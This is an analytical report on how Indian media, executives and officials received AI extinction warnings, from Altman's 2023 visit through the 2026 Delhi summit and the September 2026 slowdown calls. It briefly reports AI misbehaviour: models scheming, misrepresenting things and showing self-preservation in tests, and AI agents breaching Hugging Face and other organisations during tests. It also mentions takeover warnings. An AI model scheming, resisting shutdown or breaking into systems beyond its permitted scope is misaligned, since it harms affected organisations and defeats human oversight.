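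Several of those articles put other subjects ahead of the warning. BOOM quoted the warning about existential risk under a headline about jobs. The Hindu's Reuters story was about Altman's promise that regulation would spare smaller companies. Phartiyal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (2023) led with state funding and gave one sentence to Altman's fear that AI might cause significant harm. The Economic Times hosted Altman itself, but its podcast, The Morning Brief, advertised *The Economic Times Conversations with Sam Altman, CEO, OpenAI* with the investor frenzy and the fear of unemployment. Inc42 ran a headline on existential risk, but a day later its *Looking To Invest In Indian Startups* led with Altman's interest in funding Indian start-ups and repeated the warning further down.

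Altman made it easy for the founders to ignore the extinction warning. He had told the audience that the only regulation OpenAI wanted was "on ourselves and people bigger", and he gave the same answer when asked whether he wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Even a founder in the room who believed everything he said about existential risk had nothing to do about it, whereas his remark about foundation models affected the founders' own plans. A week earlier, with no quarrel to distract anyone, news reports in India had quoted no local response to the extinction statement, so business leaders would probably have left the warning largely unanswered even without Gurnani's tweet.

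Later accounts made the claim much stronger. By September 2023, Wadhwa and Gupta (2023), in *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI*, told readers of the American magazine Fortune that Altman had declared India incapable of building a ChatGPT. They misdated the remark to January, five months before the visit, and used it as evidence of Silicon Valley's "god complex". Vivek Wadhwa, an Indian-born entrepreneur and academic in the United States, repeated the claim to an Indian audience in January 2025. *Breaking Myths About India's AI Capabilities* (Wadhwa, 2025) says that Altman bluntly advised Indian engineers not to try. This repeats half of Altman's answer and reverses the meaning of the other half.

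Wadhwa's counter-example was Project Indus, an Indian language model that Tech Mahindra had built for less than $5 million after Gurnani took up the challenge. It shows that an Indian company could train a model cheaply, but Altman's claim was about competing with OpenAI. Wadhwa also criticised the Infosys co-founders Nandan Nilekani and N. R. Narayana Murthy for similar doubts. Nilekani wanted the country to concentrate on computing infrastructure and cloud services, and Murthy questioned whether it could yet build a large language model. Altman's pessimism was therefore a respectable position among Indian business leaders, and he became its symbol because he was a foreigner and expressed it on a stage in Delhi.

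### The return in February 2025

Altman returned to India on 5 February 2025 for a public talk with Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, and closed meetings with founders and investors. According to Man's World India's *From 'Hopeless' To Hopeful* (2025), he now said that "India should be doing everything", meaning chips, models and applications, and should be among the leaders of the AI revolution.

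By his 2025 visit, Altman had changed his tone more than his opinion. Storyboard18 quoted him saying that his 2023 comment had perhaps been taken out of context, but that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. India had become OpenAI's second-largest market, with three times as many users as a year before, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a strong model that it claimed to have built cheaply. Altman doubted the figure ("there are some zeros missing") but conceded that the model was good. Vaishnaw pointed out that India had sent a mission to the Moon at a fraction of the usual cost and asked why it could not do the same with an AI model. The founders of Paytm, a payments company, and Unacademy, an online tutoring firm, complained about OpenAI's prices.

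Coverage of Altman's 2025 visit returned to the dispute over his 2023 comments. Hindustan Times' *AI Like The Wheel, Fire, Industrial Revolution, Farm Revolution* (2025), an interview by the paper's editor-in-chief, R. Sukumar, opens with the controversial comments and whether Altman had changed his mind. Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit* recalled what he said in 2023 about jobs and regulation, along with the phrase "totally hopeless", but left out his advice to try anyway and his remarks on existential risk.

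Man's World India listed seven takeaways from the 2025 visit, and none concerned catastrophic danger. Altman may have discussed it in a closed meeting or in answers that the magazine's writer left out. Sukumar's interview did cover artificial general intelligence, and Altman had often spoken of its risks. The magazine's criticism was that nobody publicly mentioned Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher of Indian descent who had raised ethical concerns about the company's use of data and whose family disputed the official finding that his death was a suicide.

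The article's most revealing passage is about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools rather than only answering questions. Its writer looked forward to AI that "takes charge" and thought India's large technology workforce could lead in putting it to use. This step from answering to acting is what worries people who fear losing control of AI. TelecomTalk reported that week that the finance ministry had told its officers not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers, but the ministry's concern was that confidential documents might leak, not that AI might take charge.

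## How were the warnings received at the Delhi summit of February 2026?

Sam Altman returned to Delhi to speak at the India AI Impact Summit of 16 to 20 February 2026, and this time Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke too. All three had signed the extinction statement. The summit, hosted by India, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Governments had started that series because they were worried about catastrophic risk, but by 2026 most of them wanted to discuss other subjects.

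### From safety to impact

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and South Korea kept the emphasis on safety in 2024. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose "impact" for 2026. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the Delhi think tank Carnegie India, counted how often the phrase "AI safety" appears in each summit's closing declaration. It appears fifteen times in the British declaration, fourteen times in the South Korean one and six times in the French one. The Delhi declaration refers to "secure and trusted AI" and does not contain the word "safety".

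A word count is a crude measure, since security covers some of the same ground. Tejas Bharadwaj, who wrote the collection's essay on safety, pointed out that one of the Delhi working groups had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing AI systems in the Global South. But the companies' promises also changed. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments on testing before release and thresholds of unacceptable risk. In Delhi, thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to evaluate those systems better in neglected languages. Both Delhi promises are useful, but neither would help anyone detect a loss of control over an AI system.

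Other governments also helped bring about this change. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and within months both had dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Both signed in Delhi, as did China, Russia and dozens of other countries, which Bharadwaj counted as a success for Indian diplomacy. Omitting "safety" may well have helped to secure these signatures. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for the American magazine TIME, Perrigo (2026) quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States would probably not have signed a declaration that called for international control of dangerous systems.

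The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, had complained about the change a month earlier. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, wrote that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". They did not want the old agenda back, because they thought the earlier summits had produced promises about a narrow band of future risks and neglected present ones, such as harm to workers, to competition and to children online. They feared that in Delhi "impact" would become a sales pitch, with India offering its huge population to American companies as customers and as a source of data.

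Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had a similar complaint. In *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026), he said that the organisers treated technology companies as the equals of national governments, and that the summit worked mainly as "political theater". The event's sharpest critics objected to the power of the companies and were no more interested in extinction than the organisers were.

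Writers at Carnegie India viewed the new theme more favourably. Nidhi Singh wrote that the summit had established diffusion, the spread of a technology from its makers into everyday use, as a legitimate aim of global cooperation that need not wait until governments had dealt with safety. Bharadwaj wrote that discussion had "gradually matured" from existential threats to making AI trustworthy and useful. He documents a change in governments' interests, which is not evidence that the danger has become smaller, though "matured" suggests that they had outgrown a naive worry.

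Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the American think tank to which Carnegie India belongs, attended all four summits. In the podcast episode *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he denied that Delhi's conversations about crop yields, public services and jobs had diluted the safety agenda. He thought the rest of the world would not take part in that agenda without them. He also thought people still did not take loss of control seriously enough, and cited early evidence of models scheming, misrepresenting things and, in controlled tests, showing signs of self-preservation. These views are consistent only if a later summit brings the larger audience back to loss of control. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

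### What the visitors said about danger

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman made the boldest prediction, saying on 19 February that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". He said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He called this an extraordinary statement and admitted that OpenAI could be wrong. As evidence, he said that AI systems had gone from struggling with school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics in little more than a year.

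Altman had told a Delhi audience in 2023 that AI was an existential risk. He did not use the phrase in this speech, and the catastrophe he described was mainly political. He said the result could be "ruin" if one company or country controlled the technology, and he rejected "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". He accepted that some things would go wrong if control were shared, but he preferred that to one thing going "mega wrong". He only briefly mentioned alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

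Altman partly acknowledged a drawback of sharing power widely. He expected freely available biological models to help people create new pathogens, and the more people have such models, the more likely it is that one of them will try. His answer was "resilience", a defence by the whole of society, but he did not describe it in any detail. He also repeated his 2023 proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, adding that it should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The proposal had little chance after Kratsios rejected global governance the next day.

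Amodei spoke for about five minutes. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he says that AI models will surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI agents more capable than most people and able to coordinate at superhuman speed. He then listed three concerns: the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. He did not connect autonomous behaviour with loss of control, and a listener new to the subject might have thought he meant something like self-driving cars.

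Amodei gave far more time to Anthropic's new office in Bengaluru, its partnership with Infosys and its work with Indian non-profits. His one concrete offer on safety was to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks. But he called the chance to study AI's economic effects with India a "particularly strong opportunity", so he too ranked jobs above loss of control as a subject for Delhi. In Perrigo's account, he also suggested that advanced AI might bring India annual growth of 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for rich countries, though he conceded that the numbers might "sound absurd".

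Hassabis was more optimistic than Altman about what science could do. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a round-up of the speeches, quotes him saying that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years. He expected "something like 10 times the impact of the industrial revolution" at ten times the speed. Perrigo noted that a year earlier his estimate for artificial general intelligence had been five to ten years. Hassabis wanted researchers to use the scientific method to learn what the systems can do and then build guardrails and monitoring around them. In these reports, he did not say what should happen if AI progressed faster than that research.

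The round-up also includes the chairs of Reliance, Tata, Wipro and HCLTech, four of India's largest companies in energy, technology and services. It quotes none of them responding to the predictions of superintelligence. Mukesh Ambani of Reliance predicted "super abundance" and said that India could not afford to "rent intelligence". Rishad Premji of Wipro expected a divide between people who adapt and people who hesitate. Roshni Nadar Malhotra of HCLTech called responsible AI a foundation, but the test she proposed, whom AI serves, concerns fairness rather than control.

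The plainest warning came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In an interview at the summit with the French news agency AFP, published by Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a dereliction of duty. He warned that AI systems could take control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage".

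Russell believed that each of the main chief executives wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because investors would fire him. He said some had told him so privately. Outsiders can't verify those conversations, but his explanation fits the comparison with overfishing that the Center for AI Safety made in 2023. It also gives governments outside the United States a role, since an agreement between states could free the companies from the race. Russell said he had come to Delhi to help governments understand this. He also tied his warning to an Indian worry, saying that AI was bound to replace back-office workers because companies were building "human imitators".

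Yoshua Bengio brought the most systematic account of the risks, the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after Bletchley and that he chaired. He was due to discuss it at the Canadian embassy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, for the American magazine Fortune, that a roadblock held Bengio up for 45 minutes and that he gave his address by a blurry video link instead. He reached a dinner with Narendra Modi that evening. Like many journalists that week, Nolan wrote about the traffic and left out the report's findings.

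### Modi on fear

Prime Minister Modi contrasted two attitudes to AI. Some people, in his account, are frightened of it and talk about nothing else, while others expect it to bring good fortune. "India does not see fear in AI," he said. "India sees fortune in AI." These quotations are from the official English text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Modi spoke in Hindi, contrasting *bhay* (fear) with *bhagya*, which means good luck or destiny more than money.

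It is not clear whom Modi meant. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all talked about cures or growth as well as danger, and even Russell did not deny that AI could be useful. The line is a weak answer to the extinction statement, because how a country feels about a danger does not affect whether it is real. Modi may not have intended it as an answer, since he was inviting companies to invest in India and had little reason to dwell on catastrophe.

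Elsewhere in the speech, Modi took the dangers more seriously. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose "destructive force" people had seen along with its benefits, and said that AI without direction leads to disruption. The extinction statement had referred to nuclear war, whereas Modi meant a technology that can do good or harm depending on who guides it.

Modi also said that people must give AI an open sky "but keep the command in our own hands", and compared this to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. People who fear losing control of AI also want humans to keep command, but GPS cannot drive the car, whereas the AI agents that Amodei described would act for themselves. The specific harms Modi proposed remedies for were deepfakes, which he wanted companies to label the way food producers label nutrition, and AI that is unsafe for children.

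Indian news outlets made Modi's remarks more pointed. Hindustan Times, in *'India sees fortune in AI, not fear'* (2026), reported him as saying that "some countries" might view AI with apprehension. In the official text he contrasts groups of people rather than countries, so the paper's version made fear of AI sound foreign. The headline of *AI में भारत का उज्ज्वल भविष्य* ("India's bright future in AI"), on the Hindi site Webdunia, has Modi declaring that jobs will increase, not fall. He did call the future of work an opportunity, but he also said that it was hard to predict and would depend on people's decisions. Webdunia thus presented the fear that Modi dismissed as mainly a fear of unemployment.

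### Headlines and what lay beneath them

Perrigo reported that security staff restricted entry at short notice on 19 February, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty. Carnegie India put attendance over the whole summit at about 600,000. Nearly everyone in India who learned what the three men said therefore did so through the media.

Several outlets reported Altman's speech within hours, and they emphasized different parts of it. AFP's story, which a South African paper ran as *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (Independent on Saturday, 2026), opened with his call for rules and a global agency. Goreja's *India well positioned to lead, shape future of AI* (2026), in Business Standard, opened with Altman's praise for India. Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026) also emphasized that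 praise, though its list of key points mentioned the danger of totalitarian control. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Sam Altman lauds India's leadership in advanced AI tech* (2026) put his prediction of superintelligence in the synopsis under the headline.

Altman said all these things, and he said the flattering ones first, so the Indian editors did not distort the speech. They chose the part about their own country, as editors everywhere tend to do. One exception was Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which put the global regulator in the headline and reported both the comparison with a nuclear agency and the prediction of superintelligence within a couple of years.

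Coverage of Amodei followed much the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *Country of geniuses in the data centre* (2026) quoted his whole sentence about autonomous behaviour, misuse and displacement, and his offer to test models with India, but its headline, that he "bets big on India", conveyed his investment rather than his worries. Outlook Business, a financial magazine, published both kinds of coverage. *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (Outlook Business, 2026) began with the three risks. *India Is a Critical Testing Ground for AI, Says Anthropic CEO* was about India as a place to try out new tools and a fast-growing market for Anthropic's model Claude. Amodei had spoken of testing AI for safety, but this second article used "testing" to mean trying out a product on customers.

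CIOL, an Indian trade site for technology managers, narrowed the message most. Its writer presented Amodei's speech as a "quiet warning" about how fast India's workforce and institutions would have to adapt, and left out autonomous behaviour and misuse. This was partly because Amodei himself had stressed the economic questions. Some Indian journalists did report the safety concerns. *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026), an article in the business publication The Core, reported that Altman, Amodei and Vishal Sikka, an Indian technologist who founded the software company Vianai, all thought it important to address safety risks.

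One prime-time television commentary on the summit is available in print. Rajat Sharma presents a nightly programme on India TV, which published his remarks as *How will AI change India?* (India TV). He began with Modi's vision, followed by President Macron's praise for India's digital payments, Google's $15 billion investment and Ambani's promise to spend ten lakh crore rupees (about $110 billion) over seven years. He reported that Altman said India would be one of the world's biggest AI markets and that AI would solve the job problems it caused. He did not mention superintelligence, Amodei or Hassabis.

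At the end, Sharma turned to the risks, naming harm to children, lost jobs and deepfakes. He concluded that nothing can stop AI, that people must control it as fast as it advances, and that there is "no time left to pause". This is strange, because people have less chance of controlling AI if it is advancing too fast for anyone to stop and think. Like the columnists who had called the 2023 pause letter unworkable, Sharma thought a pause was impossible, but he went further and treated this as a reason for haste.

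The sums involved explain much of the emphasis. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment around the summit, including $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from the Adani group, and Tata agreed to build a data centre with OpenAI. For an Indian business editor these were the largest stories of the week, and they were certain, whereas superintelligence was a forecast. The visiting chief executives were also partners in some of the deals, and Perrigo described them as in "dealmaking mode". A warning from an executive who is opening an office sounds less urgent than the same warning from Russell.

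The summit photograph did not help the warnings gain attention. Modi clasped the hands of the leaders on either side of him and invited all thirteen on stage to raise theirs in a chain, but Altman and Amodei, standing together, avoided each other's hands and raised their fists. The picture went viral. In *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired*, a report for the Associated Press, O'Brien (2026) quoted Altman telling the Indian news site Moneycontrol, "I didn't know what was happening." O'Brien also noted that Amodei and others had left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, promising a clearer focus on the safety of human-level AI. Social media users treated the moment as a symbol of rivalry and gave little attention to the part safety had played in the split.

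Nolan also reported hours of gridlock, stolen devices, a shirtless protest, and an Indian university that left the exhibition after its staff passed off a Chinese robot dog as their own. These incidents had some relevance to the debate on risk, because Modi had claimed that India was leading and shaping the AI revolution. The summit's critics saw the robot dog as a sign of how far the country still had to go. The incidents do not bear on whether the visitors' predictions were right.

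### The quarrel in June

Indian politicians argued about the summit again four months later, after Amodei criticised it. Asked about the unjoined hands in an interview with the American news agency Bloomberg, he called the event "extremely disorganized". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India's AI Summit 'disorganized'*, Sunil (2026) reported for The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, that Amitabh Dubey of the opposition Congress party had posted a clip of the remark. Dubey's colleague Abhishek Singhvi said that AI had stood for "Artificial Image Management" at the summit.

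Amit Malviya, who runs information technology for Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), replied that the "India-loathing Congress ecosystem" was circulating an edited clip to malign a hugely successful event. He said the clip left out Amodei's explanation that such things are common at AI summits around the world. If so, Amodei's full answer was milder than the clip, just as Altman's "totally hopeless" remark in 2023 was milder when quoted in full.

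In Sunil's account, neither party brought up Amodei's remarks in Delhi about autonomous behaviour or misuse. Congress could have asked what the government had done about his offer to test models, and the BJP could have cited the offer as proof that the summit had achieved something. A more pressing matter had also come up that month, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models on national security grounds. The company took both offline, so Indian users lost access because of another government's decision.

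On 19 June, Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?* (2026) responded to Amodei's criticism and the political controversy around it by examining India's shortage of advanced chips, data centres and research, and how far the country lagged behind the United States and China.

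## How did Indian coverage change after the AI incidents and slowdown calls of 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI laboratories called for slower AI development. Indian news reports included more of the argument that AI is dangerous than they had in 2023, and for a few days they also linked the warnings to Indian share prices.

Indian business journalists were already writing that summer about fears of an AI bubble, rather than fears that AI was dangerous. India trains few large models, but many of its listed companies supply the buildings, cables and machines that AI needs. In June Outlook Money, a personal finance magazine, reported a sell-off in which Netweb Technologies, which supplies AI servers, fell 8.27 per cent in a day. Black Box, a network company, fell 6.22 per cent; Anant Raj, a property developer expanding into data centres, 5.73 per cent; and E2E Networks,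 a cloud computing provider, 5 per cent. In early July some of these shares fell by up to 10 per cent in a day. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Crash Loading?*, investors doubted that AI companies would earn enough to justify their share prices.

### The resignation and the essay

Over the same months, the danger that the 2023 signatories had warned about became less hypothetical. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The news agency AFP later reported that nearly 700 agents were involved. At the end of the month, the Turkish agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

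Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned early in September. The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Unlike the extinction statement, his warning gives a date. It is also a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, which outsiders can't easily check. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up some shares in the company. A few days later Anthropic published a report on how people had used its Claude models for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud.

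Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* (2026) was online by 10:32 that night, Indian time. The editors filed it under World News, and their summary included both his view that not developing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and his view that "building it too fast is reckless."

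The next day the news site IBTimes India published a longer account, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta explained in the second paragraph that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand, test and control it, which is the core of the argument about loss of control. Gupta also reported that Amodei had pointed to the recent cyber incidents as evidence, and that Amodei wanted to slow AI development, not end it, and expected progress to remain rapid even so.

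Amodei's plan was more modest than the six-month halt in the pause letter. He proposed giving independent evaluators the same access to a laboratory's systems as its employees. The Indian agency ANI reported the plan's other two parts, industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

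Most of what Indian readers heard that week was about dangers less severe and more immediate than extinction. The Korea Times reported that Amodei's most alarming forecast was that within six to twelve months AI agents might be "capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an economic catastrophe, but people would survive it. Altman did speak of extinction in a separate interview and called the risk "unacceptable".

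### The share falls of 15 September

Investors reacted to Amodei's essay on Monday 14 September. In early trading in New York, the Philadelphia index of chipmakers fell 5.1 per cent and Nvidia fell 3.6 per cent. The Japanese investment company SoftBank fell by as much as 13.2 per cent. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of safety concerns. Indian shares had last traded on Friday, so investors in Mumbai could not respond until Tuesday.

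That afternoon Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI Stock Crash* (2026) reported a heavy fall in Indian shares linked to AI and data centres, naming Netweb, E2E Networks, Black Box and Anant Raj. In the headline the editors asked what investors were afraid of, using the word *khauf*, which is closer to dread than to worry. They answered that the worldwide selling of technology shares had raised questions about the pace of AI development, its risks and its future returns. So a Hindi-speaking investor could have come across the laboratory chiefs' warnings that day as an explanation for why their shares had fallen.

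"Crash" is too strong a word for at least one of the four stocks. Business Standard's *Sensex settles 778 pts lower; Nifty ends below 23,150* (2026) reports that Anant Raj fell 2.08 per cent on the day, less than the indices of property companies (4.04 per cent) and small companies (2.40 per cent). Anant Raj had fallen much further on that day in June, when the heads of the laboratories had said nothing new. Outlook Business' *Why Investors Are Ditching High-Flying Domestic AI Stocks* (2026) describes Black Box's slight fall in October as the end of seven months of gains, so the stock must have recovered soon enough to finish September higher than it began.

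The whole market fell on 15 September, mostly for reasons other than AI. The Sensex, an index of thirty large companies, lost 777.94 points, or 1.04 per cent, and closed at 74,003.82. The broader Nifty 50 fell 1.19 per cent to a five-month low. Business Standard's *Shares tumble as rising oil prices and bond yields intensify pressure* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to oil and bond yields. Brent crude had passed $108 a barrel after attacks on Saudi Arabian energy infrastructure, the yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5 per cent, and investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the next day. State Bank of India, ICICI Bank and Reliance Industries dragged the Nifty down most.

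The decline had also begun well before Amodei wrote anything. By Tuesday afternoon, the Sensex had lost more than 2,200 points since the start of the month and had closed higher only twice, according to Business Standard's *Bears growl on D-St! Sensex tanks 2,200pts in Sept; key reasons explained* (2026). Tuesday's fall was about a third of that loss. Foreign institutions had sold a net 11,069 crore rupees' worth of Indian shares over thirty days (a crore is ten million), only 931 crore of it in the latest session, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sensex Crashes 778 Points, Nifty Slumps 280 Points Below 23,200*.

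AI had its clearest effect on the shares that rose. HCL Technologies rose 3.95 per cent, the largest gain in the Nifty, while Infosys rose 3.79 per cent and Tata Consultancy Services 2.28 per cent. According to Business Standard, they rose because talk of slower AI development had eased fears of rapid disruption to traditional IT services. AI agents increasingly do the work that these companies sell, so slower development would give them more time to adapt. A weaker rupee also helps companies that earn in dollars, but the rupee fell only about 0.4 per cent that day, far too little to explain gains of nearly 4 per cent.

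Business Standard's final report of the evening, *Rising crude oil, yields sour Nifty; expiry auction adds the sting* (2026), described IT shares as the "bright spot" in its summary. The editors tagged it with OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither name appears in the headline or summary.

Shares in Infosys, which Amodei had told the Delhi summit was Anthropic's partner in India, rose sharply on the first trading day after he warned that his own industry was moving too fast. Investors seem to have read his essay as a sign that AI might slow down, which would hurt companies that house the machines and help companies whose work AI might take. Share prices could hardly have shown a fear of extinction, because an investor who expected everyone to die would have no reason to prefer Infosys to Netweb.

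### Would the companies stop?

The share falls had not settled whether AI companies would slow down, and a week later Avik Das (2026) took up that question on the news site Rediff in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* He wrote that the AI world seemed to have turned upside down in a week, with founders who used to gloat about their models now agreeing that the models could threaten humanity unless restrained. He added Google DeepMind to the companies whose leaders had backed stronger safety measures, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to slow down.

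Das did quote an Indian, Pankit Desai, who co-founded and runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek. Desai said that the companies needed to "walk the talk". He accepted that they wanted regulation and more human oversight to prevent agents from going rogue, but he did not believe they would stop developing models.

Desai said the companies face competitive and business pressure, and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. He doubted that countries divided into opposing camps would agree on anything. He also said that improving a technology once required skilled people but now requires "only infrastructure capital", so the companies have little reason to stop.

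The columnists who called the pause letter unworkable in 2023 had already made most of this argument. Desai's point about capital is newer, and it can support the opposite conclusion. If progress depends mainly on enormous data centres and scarce chips, only a few organisations can advance AI, and governments can see where they build. A slowdown would then be easier to police than if it depended on watching thousands of engineers. His point about trust between governments is harder to answer. The American government showed little interest in restraint that week, since President Trump had spoken of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

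Desai's reasons do not address whether the danger is real. Someone who expected a loss of control within a few years could agree with all of them and be far more frightened as a result. Desai runs a security company, so he is well placed to judge rogue agents breaking into computer systems, but that does not make him an authority on extinction or US-China relations.

Das also reported that OpenAI's agents had solved a decades-old mathematical problem within hours, and regretted that the alarm had overshadowed this achievement. The achievement is relevant to the alarm, because a machine that can do this is much harder to dismiss as a program that strings likely words together, as critics in DailyO had described ChatGPT in 2023. The article advised many businesses to make do with cheaper, less capable models for now.

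### 2023 and 2026 compared

The news reports of September 2026 differ in a few ways from those that followed the extinction statement in 2023. The sample has only three reports from 2023, in The Wire, DailyO and Entrepreneur India, and fewer than ten articles from 2026, nearly all in other publications, so some of the differences may be between outlets. It also leaves out television and is too small to show whether Indian newsrooms published more about the danger than before.

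The speed and placement of coverage hardly changed. DailyO questioned the extinction statement within a day, and Hindustan Times reported Amodei's essay on the evening he published it. The paper labelled its report World News, which suggests that its editors still saw the matter as foreign.

The reports became more informative about the danger. The Wire and DailyO had left loss of control out of their reports on the extinction statement. In 2026 Gupta and Das both mentioned it, and Gupta tied it to things that AI systems had already done. The reports improved partly because Amodei had written a detailed essay, whereas the extinction statement was a single sentence, so a reporter who simply summarised him would explain more.

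The other, smaller change was that news reports began to include Indian voices. No Indian commented in the three 2023 reports. In 2026 Das quoted Desai, but that was ten days after the essay, and Gupta relied on Amodei, Altman and Musk. There was more Indian argument outside the news reports. Mint examined the companies' motives, the technologist Vishal Sikka rejected the warnings, and some columnists urged India to act.

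Business Standard is the only publication with substantial coverage in both 2023 and 2026, and the subject of that coverage changed. In 2023 its columnists discussed whether people were right to fear AI. Its September 2026 market reports mention the call for caution as one reason some shares fell and others rose. Columns and market reports are different kinds of article, so this does not prove that the paper lost interest in the danger. But investors who read only the market pages would have learned how the warnings affected prices and very little about why anyone had issued them.

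### October and November

Indian AI shares fell much further in October, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Mint's *US AI sell-off* reports that 34 of the 42 Indian companies on a Goldman Sachs list of AI-related shares lost value that month, by an average of 7 per cent. Anant Raj lost 25 per cent, about twelve times its loss on 15 September. Outlook Business reported that E2E Networks and ESDS Software, another AI infrastructure company, fell 20 to 23 per cent in October.

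By mid-November, makers of optical fibre were doing worst. Ranjan reported in Business Standard (*AI sell-off hits Indian smallcaps*) that Sterlite Technologies had lost 27 per cent in a month and HFCL 29 per cent. Sterlite's shares were still worth nearly six times their price a year earlier. Vinit Bolinjkar, head of research at the brokerage Ventura, told Ranjan that the underlying opportunity was intact.

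These papers quoted Indian analysts, who talked about debt. Vikas Swami of InCred Capital blamed higher borrowing costs and the possibility that the big cloud companies would spend less than investors had hoped. Apoorva Khandelwal of Anand Rathi, another brokerage, described an emerging "anti-AI trade", in which investors worried about debt-funded AI spending. He also mentioned power shortages, delays to American data centres and tighter regulation. The regulation might be a result of the September warnings, but it worried him because it could slow construction.

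Dhruvaraj (2026), in the New Indian Express article *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns puts Indian IT companies*, reported that investors reassessing AI shares had shifted towards IT services companies in October. These companies had also gained in September, but that was because AI might progress more slowly than expected, rather than because it might earn less.

Mint's explainer was mainly about what these events meant for India. The country is largely a market for AI developed elsewhere. More than 100 million Indians use ChatGPT every week, while the Indian developer Sarvam AI has raised about $280 million, only 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's $140 billion. Mint saw a "double risk" for India, because the American sell-off could spread and the country had failed to produce an AI application able to compete with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The article describes Anthropic as a company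 that is seeking a valuation of nearly $2 trillion and acknowledges in its share-sale documents that it may never make a profit.

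## Is extinction risk a rich country's concern?

India mostly uses AI that other countries build. Mint counted this as a weakness, but many Indian executives, officials and columnists see it as a reason to leave the argument about extinction to richer countries.

Their strongest case is that Indian companies do not train the most powerful models, so an Indian slowdown would make nobody safer. India gains by bringing existing AI to people who lack doctors, teachers and lawyers. Officials, money and public attention are scarce, so devoting them to a remote danger leaves less for health, farming and schooling. Delay also harms people. If other people's caution keeps a cheap AI screening tool out of a woman's district, her cancer may not be caught early.

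### Nilekani's case

The best-known advocate of this view is Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, who led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. In April 2025 he told a Carnegie India conference that AI needed a "reality check". According to Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI* (2025), he expected adoption to take 10 to 15 years generally but much less in India, which already had digital systems for identity and payments. He worried about reliability, ministries that do not share data, and the public's low tolerance for machine error. He said people accept a few hundred thousand road deaths, but one death caused by an autonomous car sets its maker back two years.

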